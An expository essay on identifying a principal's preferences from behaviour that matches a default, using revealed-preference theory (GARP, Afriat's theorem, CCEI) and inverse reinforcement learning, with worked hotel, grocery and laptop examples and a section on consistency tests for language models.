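# When a principal's preferences can be identified from behavior that resembles the default

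## The question and the terms it needs

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists call it revealed preference and have applied it widely to shoppers and savers. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a sequence of actions and searches for a goal that would explain them. Both approaches are now relevant to AI agents, software that books, buys or writes on someone's behalf and has to learn what that person wants. Because people find it hard to put their wants into words, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares written instructions with a record of the user's past choices as ways to inform an agent.

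Past choices can also be weak evidence of what a person wants, because people often do exactly what the agent would have done anyway, or what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Someone who accepts the suggested hotel or leaves a draft unedited has given some evidence, but people with quite different wants would have behaved the same way. How much can such evidence settle, and what would settle the rest?

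### Three hotels

A traveler needs a room near a meeting. Three hotels have vacancies, and each hotel has a score out of ten for quiet and another for nearness. The traveler puts weight *w* on quiet and 1 − *w* on nearness, where *w* is between 0 and 1.

| Hotel | Quiet | Nearness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8*w* |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8*w* |

The traveler's AI agent does not know *w*. With no information about this traveler, it would book B, the good all-rounder. The traveler looks through the list and picks B too.

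B scores at least as well as A when 8 ≥ 2 + 8*w*, which means *w* ≤ 0.75. It scores at least as well as C when 8 ≥ 10 − 8*w*, which means *w* ≥ 0.25. So B is best for every weight from 0.25 to 0.75, with a tie at each end. The agent can now rule out only a traveler who cares about almost nothing but quiet or almost nothing but nearness. A traveler with *w* = 0.3 leans toward nearness and one with *w* = 0.7 leans toward quiet, but both would book B every week for a year. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) opens with a very similar pair of customers.

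Now suppose B is sold out. The traveler has to choose between A and C, whose scores are equal at *w* = 0.5. If the traveler chooses A, *w* is between 0.5 and 0.75, and if C, it is between 0.25 and 0.5. This one booking narrows the range for *w* further than a year of bookings from the old list could. But if C had sold out instead, every traveler with *w* in the remaining range would still have chosen B over A, and the agent would have learned nothing.

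### The terms

The traveler is the *principal*, the person whose preferences the AI is meant to serve. The word comes from the economics of delegation. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) uses it in this sense for the Luce Alignment Model, which treats an AI's choices as a mixture of the principal's preferences and the AI's own. A *demonstration* is any choice, action, edit or approval by the principal that an observer uses as evidence of preference. The overall scores in the table are *utilities*, numbers that represent how much the principal likes each option. In a task with many steps, the number attached to each step is usually called a *reward*.

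"Default" has two senses, which can differ. The *default policy* is what the AI would do without information about this principal, expressed as probabilities over actions. Here it books B with probability 1. The *default option* is whatever takes effect if the principal does nothing. If the agent has reserved B and will confirm at six o'clock unless it hears otherwise, B is also the default option. But if the booking site is holding a room at C from the principal's last trip, the default option could be C while the default policy is still to book B. *Overlap* means that the demonstrated behavior is the same as, or close to, the default policy or the default option.

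Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are *observationally equivalent* on the original list because they predict the same data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans defined the term in 1949. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes a wording in which two structures are equivalent if they generate identical distributions "for all possible values of the exogenous variables", where exogenous means fixed from outside. For the traveler, the exogenous variable is the list of hotels. The two weights are not equivalent across all possible lists, because the list without B separates them, so they are equivalent only relative to the one list the principal has faced. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, makes the same point with a laboratory experiment in which the experimenter can learn how outcomes depend on temperature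 only at the temperatures the apparatus can reach.

The *identified set* contains every preference that fits the data under the stated assumptions. For a principal who picks the best hotel on the original list, and picks B, it is the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. When the set has a single member, the preference is *point-identified*. Multiplying every hotel's overall score by ten changes no choice, so economists count two utility scales that differ only in that way as one preference. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing, and added whatever assumptions they needed to reach a single answer. An interval is less precise than a single answer, but it still rules out every value outside it.

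Manski objects to settling on the simplest member of the set, because nobody has given a serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true or shown that choosing them leads to better decisions. Settling on the most central member causes a problem in the hotel example. The midpoint of the interval is 0.5, the one weight at which A and C tie, so an agent that used it would have no basis for choosing between them if B sold out.

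Whether something is identified also depends on what one wants to know. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) states the general rule that identification is relative to a target, to the distribution of the observed data and to the assumptions one maintains. The choice of B establishes that this traveler gives each quality at least a quarter of the weight, but not which of the two matters more.

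The sold-out hotel is an instance of *task variation*, the deliberate change of menus, prices, defaults or environments while the principal's preferences are assumed to stay fixed. That assumption can fail. If B sold out because a noisy festival had come to town, and the noise made the traveler care more about quiet than usual, choosing A would reveal the weight for festival week and perhaps for no other. The assumption that a change affects behavior without affecting the preference under study is an *exclusion restriction*.

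Economists first met this problem when studying markets. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with an early example from 1915. Data on pig iron seemed to show demand rising with price, but Wright realized that they showed supply instead, because changes in demand had moved the market along the supply curve. To recover a supply curve deliberately, an economist needs a variable that shifts demand but doesn't directly affect supply, such as buyers' income. Income can't be used to identify the supply curve if it doesn't shift demand, and the estimate will be misleading if income also affects supply directly.

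For defaults, the corresponding assumption is what Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call frame separability. Under this assumption, which option is the default may change what people choose, but not what they prefer. In their example, a change of season fails the condition because someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer actually wants different things in each season. Whether a change satisfies an exclusion restriction is a judgment about the world that people's choices often cannot confirm.

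### Testing, identifying and estimating

People who say that the data "support" a preference may mean any of three things.

They may mean that some preference fits. On the original list this is a very weak finding, because each of the three hotels is best for some weight, so no single choice could refute the weighted-score model. If the list also included a fourth hotel, D, scoring 7 for quiet and 7 for nearness, a single choice could refute it. D is worse than B on both counts, so no weight makes it best, and the model could not explain a principal who picked it. Nor could the model explain a principal who picked A from the full list, which requires *w* ≥ 0.75, and then picked C over A when B sold out, which requires *w* ≤ 0.5. A model is *testable* when some possible data would refute it. If a principal picks B from the list of four, the model has passed a test it could have failed, but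 the preference is still not pinned down, because *w* could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

They may mean instead that the data single out the preference that fits, which is identification. Koopmans separated identification from sampling error by supposing that we already knew the exact probability of every observation, as if from endless data, and asking what would still be in doubt. If the principal always books the best hotel, the probability of booking B from the original list is 1 whether *w* is 0.3 or 0.7, so knowing that probability exactly does not help us tell the two values apart. Manski concludes that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and that only better data can reduce it.

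Or they may mean that a finite sample has measured the preference fairly precisely, which is estimation. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns "how" to learn from data, from identification, which concerns "what" one can learn. Lewbel places identification logically before estimation, because no estimator can reliably converge on a value that data on the whole population would not reveal.

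A small change to the example shows a weight that is identified and yet hard to estimate. Suppose the principal does not always book the best hotel but follows the *Luce rule*, by which the probability of each option is proportional to a positive utility weight. Let that weight be *e* raised to the power β times the hotel's score, so that a larger β means fewer departures from the best option. The occasional bookings of A and C now carry information. In the long run,

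log(A bookings / B bookings) = β(8*w* − 6)

log(C bookings / B bookings) = β(2 − 8*w*)

The right-hand sides add up to −4β, so the two ratios yield β, and either equation then yields *w*. The original list, which still includes B, now point-identifies the weight.

The estimate can still be imprecise when there are few bookings. With *w* = 0.5 and β = 1, the principal books B about 79 percent of the time and A and C about 11 percent each, so twenty bookings would include roughly two of A and two of C. If the record instead has three bookings of A and one of C, the estimate is about 0.56. If it has one of A and three of C, the estimate is about 0.44. A couple of unusual bookings can therefore determine whether the traveler seems to prefer quiet or nearness. Unlike in the earlier case, more bookings from the same list would fix this problem.

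The estimate narrowed from an interval to a point entirely because of an assumption about how people depart from their best option. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." If the principal departs from B for some other reason, such as a colleague's recommendation, the agent would still compute a precise weight from the same two equations, but it could be wrong.

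### Why a principal might match the default

So far we have assumed that the principal looks at all three hotels and picks the best, or usually the best. Under overlap, that is only one possible explanation of the choice.

On that account, the principal shares the AI's top choice, B, but not necessarily the rest of its ranking. A principal with *w* = 0.3 puts C second and one with *w* = 0.7 puts A second, so even a sincere match can hide opposite views about the next-best option.

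The principal may also be indifferent. If they only need a few hours' sleep before an early meeting, all three hotels may be equally good, and they may have taken B just because it was there. At the weights at either end of the interval, the principal is indifferent only between B and one other hotel.

The principal may also have failed to notice the alternatives. Goldin and Reck model such people as passive choosers, who consider only the default option. If the agent displayed B with a button marked "confirm" and the principal pressed it without opening the list, *w* could be anything from 0 to 1, so even the modest conclusion about extreme weights no longer follows. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists passive choice among five factors that make people's choices more likely to differ from what they actually want.

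Finally, the principal may have noticed a better hotel but found changing the booking too much trouble. Suppose the principal keeps B unless A or C scores more than *k* points higher. With *k* = 1, the identified set widens to the interval from 0.125 to 0.875. Neither A nor C can beat B by more than 2 points, so once *k* reaches 2, every weight is consistent with keeping B.

Inattention and the effort of changing are explanations that depend on B being the default option, the one that takes effect if the principal does nothing. They are far less plausible when the principal has typed the hotel's name into an empty box, even if the agent's default policy was to book the same hotel. Goldin and Reck point out that if randomly assigned groups face different defaults and choose differently, and frame separability holds, then the assumption that everyone chooses what they prefer must be false.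 This test doesn't reveal what the people swayed by the default would have preferred.

### When a misreading does harm

An agent that misreads the match can go a long time without making a visible mistake. While the list of hotels stays the same, it books B, as the principal did. If the principal overlooked a better hotel, the agent repeats that loss but doesn't add to it. The agent's own error appears only when the task changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of actions, describes the same pattern: rewards that imply identical behavior in one environment can imply different behavior once actions lead to different outcomes. If a principal has *w* = 0.3 and the agent has settled on 0.7, every booking is right until B sells out. The agent then books A, which is worth 4.4 to this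 principal, even though C, worth 7.6, still has rooms.

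## Testing whether choices fit any preference at all

In the hotel example, choosing B ruled out extreme weights only because we assumed that the traveler adds up two scores with fixed weights. Without that assumption, we first have to ask whether the choices could have come from any stable preference at all. Economists can answer this question completely for one kind of data, a list of a shopper's purchases and the prices the shopper faced each time. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test such a list, recover preferences from it and forecast new purchases without assuming any particular formula for utility.

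Suppose a principal, Ruth, buys rice and beans. In March rice costs 1 per kilo and beans cost 2, and Ruth buys one kilo of rice and two of beans, written (1, 2). In April the prices swap, and Ruth buys (2, 1).

In March, Ruth paid 5 for the basket (1, 2), when the April basket, (2, 1), would have cost only 4. In April, Ruth paid 5 for (2, 1), when (1, 2) would have cost 4. If Ruth prefers more food to less, the March purchase means that Ruth strictly prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), because Ruth could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on extra food. The April purchase means the opposite, so no stable preference fits both. Buying each basket in the other month would have given Ruth the same food over the two months for 8 instead of 10.

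### Afriat's theorem

In the general test, purchase *t* consists of a list of prices *p*ₜ and a basket of quantities *x*ₜ, and *p*ₜ·*y* is the cost of any basket *y* at those prices. The basket *x*ₜ is *revealed preferred* to *y* if *y* cost no more than *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ, and *strictly* revealed preferred if *y* cost less. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Ruth's two purchases form such a chain. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that comparing purchases in pairs is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more, a shopper can pass every pairwise comparison and still violate GARP through a longer chain.

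Anyone who maximizes an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Utility cannot rise from one basket to the next along a chain, so a forbidden cycle would require the first basket to have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that satisfying GARP is enough. For any finite list of purchases, four statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases fit some preference under which every basket has a better basket close by.
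2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers *λ*ₜ, one of each per purchase, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
4. The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing.

A preference "fits" if, by that preference, each basket bought is at least as good as every basket that cost no more at the time. A concave utility function never bends upward, so repeating the same addition to a basket never adds more utility than it did before.

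The conditions in statement 3 are Afriat's inequalities. We can read *u*ₜ as the utility of the basket bought and *λ*ₜ as the utility of one more unit of money at that moment. Any solution gives a utility function directly:

*U*(*x*) = the smallest, over all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)

This function fits because it never gives a basket the principal could have afforded a higher value than the one they bought. At a purchased basket *x*ₜ, the term for purchase *t* equals *u*ₜ, and Afriat's inequalities make every other term at least as large, so *U*(*x*ₜ) = *u*ₜ. If the principal could have afforded another basket *y* at the time, it cost no more than *x*ₜ. The term for purchase *t* is therefore at most *u*ₜ at *y*, and *U*(*y*) can't exceed that term. The hard part of the proof is getting *u* and *λ* from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the baskets by revealed preference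 and compute each *u* and *λ* from those of the baskets ranked above.

The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a computer can solve them by linear programming. With *N* observations, the program has 2*N* unknowns and about *N*² constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses the theorem to infer the goals of radar systems from how they respond to being probed.

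If a finite list of purchases fits any preference of the kind in statement 1, it also fits a continuous and concave utility function, as in statement 4. So an agent could never learn from such a list that its principal's true utility is not concave.

### Why "more is better" has to be assumed

Statement 1 excludes a principal who is indifferent between all baskets. Without that exclusion, every possible list of purchases would pass the test, including Ruth's, because a constant utility function fits them all. Total indifference was also one possible explanation for the traveler's choice of B. No choice the traveler makes can refute it, so the analyst has to rule it out by assumption.

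The assumption that every basket has a better one close by matters whenever a shopper passes over a cheaper basket. Under this assumption, some basket close to the cheaper one is better than it, and the shopper could have afforded that one too. The basket bought is at least as good as this nearby basket, so it is strictly better than the cheaper one.

Hotels on a list have no such prices, but Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that lets the analyst supply another ordering of what is better. We might assume that a quieter and nearer hotel is always better. Under that assumption, a traveler who picks D, which scores 7 and 7, when B scores 8 and 8 fails the test with a single choice. But a traveler who picks A from the full list and later picks C over A passes, because A and C could be equally good and both at least as good as B. The weighted-score model could not explain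 those two choices because they contradict its weights, but they are compatible with having a preference.

A richer ordering makes the test stricter. In an example from the same survey, heads and tails are equally likely. A ticket paying 1 on heads costs 2, a ticket paying 1 on tails costs 1, and someone spends 2 on a heads ticket. A single purchase can never violate GARP, but this one is inconsistent if we assume that people prefer the better gamble. The same money would have bought two tails tickets, which together pay twice as much with the same probability.

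Choices can also violate GARP even though they fit a preference. Suppose a buyer wants one item and doesn't mind which of two kinds it is. The prices are 3 and 2 on one day and 2 and 3 on the next. The buyer has 3 to spend each day and buys the more expensive kind both times, which violates GARP. But if the items come only in whole units and the leftover 1 can't buy anything, the buyer has lost nothing. Dziewulski and colleagues show that GARP applies again once leftover money has some other use, as it does for most people booking a hotel.

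### Measuring a violation

GARP gives only a yes or a no, and real shoppers make small mistakes. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian describes measures of what he calls "almost optimizing behavior." The best-known measure is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI. It counts *x*ₜ as revealed preferred to *y* only if *y* cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the principal spent, and it is the largest *e* between 0 and 1 at which the violations disappear. (Strictly, it is the upper limit of such values, which will matter in a moment.)

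Each month Ruth spent 5, and the alternative basket cost 4, or 80 percent of that. At any *e* above 0.8, both comparisons remain strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, each alternative costs the same as the reduced budget, so neither comparison is strict and the cycle is no longer a contradiction. Ruth's CCEI is therefore 0.8. Loosely, Ruth's purchases look consistent if we overlook waste of up to a fifth of the budget.

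Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can miss a violation that involves an exact tie. Suppose rice and beans had both cost 1 in March and Ruth had bought the same baskets. Both baskets would have cost 3 that month, so (1, 2) is revealed preferred to (2, 1), but not strictly. The April purchase still makes (2, 1) strictly better, which violates GARP. But any *e* below 1 drops the March comparison and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends the whole budget. Another solution is to measure how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the inconsistency. That measure is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

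### What a pass leaves open

Omar faces the same prices as Ruth and buys more of whichever good is cheaper, choosing (3, 1) in March and (1, 3) in April. Each basket costs 5 in the month he buys it and would cost 7 in the other month. He can't afford either basket in the month he buys the other, so neither is revealed preferred to the other, and he passes the test.

Afriat's inequalities show how little this settles. If we set both *λ*s to 1, they require only that the utilities of the two baskets differ by no more than 2. Writing *r* for kilos of rice and *b* for kilos of beans, here are two solutions:

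*U*(*r*, *b*) = the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 4 and 2*r* + *b* − 5

*V*(*r*, *b*) = the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 5 and 2*r* + *b* − 4

*U* assigns 1 to the basket (3, 1) and 0 to (1, 3), and *V* assigns the reverse. Both functions fit everything Omar did, so an agent choosing between the two baskets for him would have no evidence about which he prefers.

Still, his purchases rule out some preferences. Varian's method draws bounds around an *indifference curve*, the line that joins all the baskets a person likes equally. Omar must like (3, 1) better than any basket that cost less than 5 in March, such as (0, 2), and less than any basket with more of both goods, such as (4, 2). The curve through (3, 1) has to pass between these two regions, which leaves a lot of room. It could run almost straight, meaning he'd readily trade two kilos of rice for one of beans, or bend at nearly a right angle, meaning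 extra rice is of little use to him without extra beans. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, give a similar example with one purchase and acknowledge the criticism that bounds this wide are uninformative.

The bounds also allow forecasts. Suppose that in May rice and beans both cost 1 and Omar has 4 to spend, enough for either of his earlier baskets. If he bought more than three kilos of rice, the resulting basket would have cost less than 5 in March, when he chose (3, 1) instead, so he would be contradicting that choice. Buying less than one kilo of rice would contradict his April purchase in the same way. Any amount from one to three kilos is consistent with both purchases. Buying (3, 1) in May would show that he likes it at least as well as (1, 3), while buying (2, 2) would leave those two baskets unranked.

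Even if we knew Omar's complete ranking, we wouldn't know how much better one basket is than another. Any transformation of a utility function that keeps the baskets in the same order predicts the same purchases, and this allows many more changes than multiplying every hotel's score by ten. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single estimate of the utility function is not useful and that the analyst should report the whole set of functions that fit the choices. The missing information matters when an agent has to take a risk. For example, Omar's ranking of three baskets can't tell us whether he would accept an even chance of the best or the worst instead of getting the middle one for certain.

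### When more data narrow the answer to one preference

Additional purchases at new prices tighten the bounds. Economists have worked out when the bounds eventually meet, given assumptions about both the principal and the data.

The classic results on purchases are Andreu Mas-Colell's, which *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) summarizes and extends. In 1978 Mas-Colell considered lists of purchases that grow until the prices come arbitrarily close to every possible price. Under a condition that limits how abruptly purchases can respond to income, all the preferences that fit the growing list converge to the one that produced it. Some such condition is necessary, because in 1977 Mas-Colell had constructed two different preferences, both increasing and both favoring mixtures over extremes, that lead to the same purchase at every price and income.

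Kübler and colleagues asked whether a finite list of purchases can show which of two baskets a principal prefers. They assume that preferences are smooth, which among other things means that indifference curves have no corners, and that the purchases eventually come close to every basket in some region. If the principal strictly prefers one basket in that region to another, a finite number of purchases will reveal it, but nobody can say in advance how many. Any finite list leaves some pairs of baskets undecided, typically those that are close to equally good. They say their results do not apply directly to empirical work.

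Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study choices between pairs of options, which are closer to what an agent sees when it asks its principal to pick one of two. They require that the options offered come arbitrarily close to every possible option and that every pair of them eventually comes up. They also rule out preferences with regions of indifference by requiring that whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options close to these two with a strict preference between them. The set of preferences under consideration must also be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Under these conditions, all the preferences that fit the data converge to a single one.

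They show that without closedness, hypotheses that fit every choice can lead to the wrong preference in the limit. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter never offers 0. Under a rival hypothesis, utility is highest at 0, drops steeply to its lowest point at some tiny number, and then rises steadily as the numbers increase to 1. If that tiny number is smaller than any the experimenter has offered, the rival predicts every choice correctly. As the experimenter offers smaller numbers, a rival with its low point closer to 0 will still fit, and in the limit the person seems to be indifferent between 0 and every other number. Assuming from the start that larger is better would exclude these rivals.

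A second theorem in the same paper allows for mistakes. The principal only has to pick the better option more often than not, and the analyst chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. Preselected options can break this condition. For example, a principal might accept the agent's preselected option 60 percent of the time and otherwise pick the better option. When the agent has preselected the worse option, this principal picks the better one only 40 percent of the time. An agent that always preselects its own favorite would therefore tend to infer that the principal shares its taste, however much data it had. If the agent instead chose which option to preselect by flipping a coin, the principal would pick the better one 70 percent of the time overall, and the theorem's condition would hold.

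### How easily could someone pass by accident?

Passing the test is good evidence of consistency only if an inconsistent shopper would probably have failed. The test's *power* is the probability that a shopper who doesn't maximize any utility fails it. To calculate it, we need to assume how such a shopper behaves. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a simple benchmark, a shopper who picks a random point on each budget line.

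The test Omar passed has low power. With 5 to spend each month, a random shopper violates GARP only by buying less than 5/3 kilos of rice in March and less than 5/3 kilos of beans in April. Each happens a third of the time, so the shopper fails one time in nine. Since a random shopper would pass 89 percent of the time, Omar's pass gives very little reason to think that he has a consistent preference.

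The test has no power when the budget lines don't cross. If both prices had doubled in April, or if Omar had had more to spend at March prices, no pair of baskets could have violated GARP. So a long record of purchases at similar relative prices may provide almost no test of consistency.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) describes alternatives to Bronars's benchmark. James Andreoni and colleagues simulate purchases by drawing from those that real people made, which is more realistic than picking at random. They also ask how much the budgets would have to change before a consistent shopper violated GARP. Omar's budgets would have to grow by more than 40 percent, from 5 to above 7, a margin large enough to indicate a weak test.

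Gauthier and colleagues ask how many purchases are needed to detect a shopper who departs from utility maximization by a given amount. They prove that if prices are random and purchases respond smoothly to them, a large enough sample will detect any such shopper with probability as close to 1 as desired. In simulations with four goods, they added errors of various sizes to otherwise rational purchases and found the sample size needed to detect 90 percent of the shoppers. The trend they fitted implies that halving the error raises the required sample size by about 37 percent. Their simulated prices varied more than real prices usually do, so tests on real data would probably detect fewer of these shoppers. To use the guarantee, an analyst must also know in advance how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which is hard to establish.

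### The principal who always buys the same thing

A principal who buys (2, 2) every month, whatever the prices, passes every test of this kind. A violation needs a strict step, in which the principal passes over a cheaper basket that is revealed preferred to the one bought. Here the only basket in the record is (2, 2), and it never costs less than itself. The CCEI is 1, and it stays at 1 however many months go by. (This takes the budget to be whatever the principal spent, as is usual. If there were money left over that had no other use, leaving it unspent would already contradict "more is better.")

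This is a different problem from Omar's. A random shopper would eventually fail the test with enough well-chosen prices, but the repeat buyer never will, because some preference would produce the same purchases. At Ruth's prices, one utility function that fits is the smaller of *r* + 2*b* − 6 and 2*r* + *b* − 6, which has a corner at (2, 2). As prices vary more widely, the corner has to become sharper, until it looks as though the principal wants rice and beans only in equal amounts. A principal who really does want them that way would make the same purchases as one who presses "repeat last order" without looking, so an agent that took the utility function at face value would mistake the second principal's habit for a very strong taste.

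The convergence results don't help either. Kübler and colleagues require the baskets bought, not just the prices, to spread over a whole region, but the repeat buyer always chooses the same basket. They also assume smooth preferences, and Dziewulski and colleagues note that no smooth utility function fits a shopper who buys the same basket at different relative prices. An analyst who was certain that the principal's preferences were smooth could therefore conclude that the repeat buyer wasn't maximizing. But the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that someone who buys left and right shoes in equal numbers wasn't maximizing.

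The traveler who books B from every list passes for the same reason, since B may be the best hotel on all of them. Adding a hotel that beats B on both quiet and nearness, with scores of 9 and 9, could expose inattention. If the traveler still booked B, no preference for quieter and nearer hotels could explain it. The agent would then know that B was not a considered choice, but it would have learned nothing about how much weight the traveler puts on quiet.

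### Applying the test to language models

The same mathematics can test an AI's choices instead of the principal's. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes giving a language model a role, a budget and a list of prices, asking it to divide the money among several goods, then repeating this with different prices and budgets. The tester computes the CCEI of the answers and uses 1 − CCEI as a score or as a penalty in training. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the test only compares the model's choices with one another. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximization, answers that satisfy it would pass any other test of that property applied to them. Andrews suggests similar tests for stated probabilities and for choices under uncertainty.

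Models have done well on simple versions of these tests. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tasks involving risk, timing, sharing with others and food. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets. Another study found that GARP violations became considerably more common when the model was assigned a persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Andrews would keep the role fixed within each batch of questions, because the test is of a single decision-maker's consistency and it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He would also put the same problem to the model in several wordings and count any resulting inconsistency against it.

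He says that passing would not mean that a model's goals are good. A model that satisfies the axioms acts on well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but "both could be terrible." The utility function also doesn't have to be the principal's. A model that always spent half the money on each of two goods would get a perfect score, because that split maximizes the product of the two quantities. It would get the same score even if it were shopping for someone allergic to one of the goods.

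## What observed actions reveal about a reward function

Omar's purchases could at best show how he ranked his baskets, not how much he preferred one to another. The traveler's occasional departures from B can reveal more if we know what causes them.

The Luce rule supplies that knowledge by assumption. If *u* is an option's utility and σ is the noise level (1/β in the notation used for the hotels), the log odds between two options depend only on the gap between their utilities, measured in units of noise:

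log(probability of B / probability of A) = (*u*(B) − *u*(A)) / σ

The traveler who booked B 79 percent of the time and A 11 percent had log odds of 2 for B over A, so B's utility was higher by twice the noise level. More bookings would only make that estimate more precise. Adding 100 to the utility of every hotel doesn't change the booking probabilities, so the bookings can't identify the level of utility. They can't identify its scale either, because a gap of 2 with a noise level of 1 produces the same bookings as a gap of 20 with a noise level of 10. The bookings therefore can't distinguish mild preferences and careful choices from strong preferences and careless choices. That difference matters to an agent deciding how much effort to spend on securing a room at B.

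Economists usually fix the level and unit of utility by convention, setting one option's utility to 0 and the noise level to 1. They call this a *normalization*. The weighted-score model of the hotels didn't need one, because the table of scores had already fixed both.

The noise has two standard explanations. Economists assume that the principal always picks the best option, but that each option's value includes a random part the observer can't see, such as a friend who happens to be staying at A that week. Computer scientists assume that the principal chooses at random and gains something from varied choices, as measured by entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching units the two accounts give identical probabilities, for both one-off choices and sequences of actions, so no record of what someone did can show which account is right.

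### When actions have consequences

Many tasks people give an agent involve decisions that affect later ones. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed.

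Suppose Lena decides every January whether to keep her laptop or replace it. The laptop is either new or old. Next January it will be old if she keeps it and new if she replaces it. Her discount factor is 0.9. Over many years she keeps the laptop 80 percent of the time, whether it is new or old. These probabilities are her *policy*, which we write as π(*a*|*s*) for action *a* in state *s*.

We can't read her reward from the policy as we read utility gaps from hotel bookings, because replacing the laptop affects next year as well as this one. Let *v*(*s*) be the *value* of a state, the total discounted reward Lena can expect from that state onward, including whatever she gains from the noise in her choices. The worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

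worth of *a* in *s* = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *v* over the next states)

If Lena follows the Luce rule with these worths in place of utilities, her log odds identify the differences in worth between actions, but not how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from better prospects later.

### One policy, many rewards

The formula for the Luce probabilities includes a sum over all the actions, and in this model the log of that sum, multiplied by σ, is exactly *v*(*s*). It follows that σ log π(*a*|*s*) equals the worth of the action minus the value of the state. Solving for the reward gives

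*r*(*s*, *a*) = σ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next states)

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that *v* in this formula can assign any number to each state. For any such *v* and any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the formula yields one reward. A principal with that reward would follow that policy, and its values would be the numbers assigned by *v*.

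Substituting the formula's reward into the worth of an action shows why. The terms for the future cancel, leaving σ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*). Since *v*(*s*) is the same for every action in a state, it drops out of the Luce probabilities, which then equal π(*a*|*s*). These probabilities add up to 1, so the log of the sum equals *v*(*s*). The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the equation that defines the values of states. Because γ is less than 1, that equation has only one solution, so the chosen numbers must be the principal's true values under this reward.

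Cao and colleagues also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* remain free. With ten states and four actions, for example, an observer has 30 equations for 40 unknown rewards. A longer record doesn't help, because the count already assumes that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, σ and γ exactly. Only one of the *n* free numbers is harmless, since raising every value equally just adds a constant to every reward.

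### Two Lenas

Lena's case has two states, so apart from the constant there is one free number. We can take it to be *c*, how much more valuable it is to have a new laptop than an old one. She keeps her laptop 80 percent of the time in both states, so with σ = 1, keeping is worth log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, more than replacing in each. The table shows the rewards for *c* = 0 and *c* = 10, after adding a constant so that keeping an old laptop earns 0.

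| Laptop | Action | Indifferent Lena (*c* = 0) | Keen Lena (*c* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0 | 10 |
| New | Replace | −1.39 | −0.39 |
| Old | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Old | Replace | −1.39 | −10.39 |

Indifferent Lena gets nothing from having a new laptop, and she loses 1.39 points when she replaces hers because doing so is a small nuisance. Keen Lena gets 10 points a year from having a new laptop but loses 10.39 when she replaces hers. The 10 points from a purchase arrive next January and are worth 9 today, so replacing the laptop also leaves her 1.39 points worse off. Each Lena keeps her laptop 80 percent of the time, in both states, forever.

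The record fits any value *c* that Lena might place on having a new laptop for a year, as long as a replacement costs her 1.39 + 0.9*c*. The value can even be negative. At *c* = −1.54, replacing is free and Lena slightly prefers old laptops.

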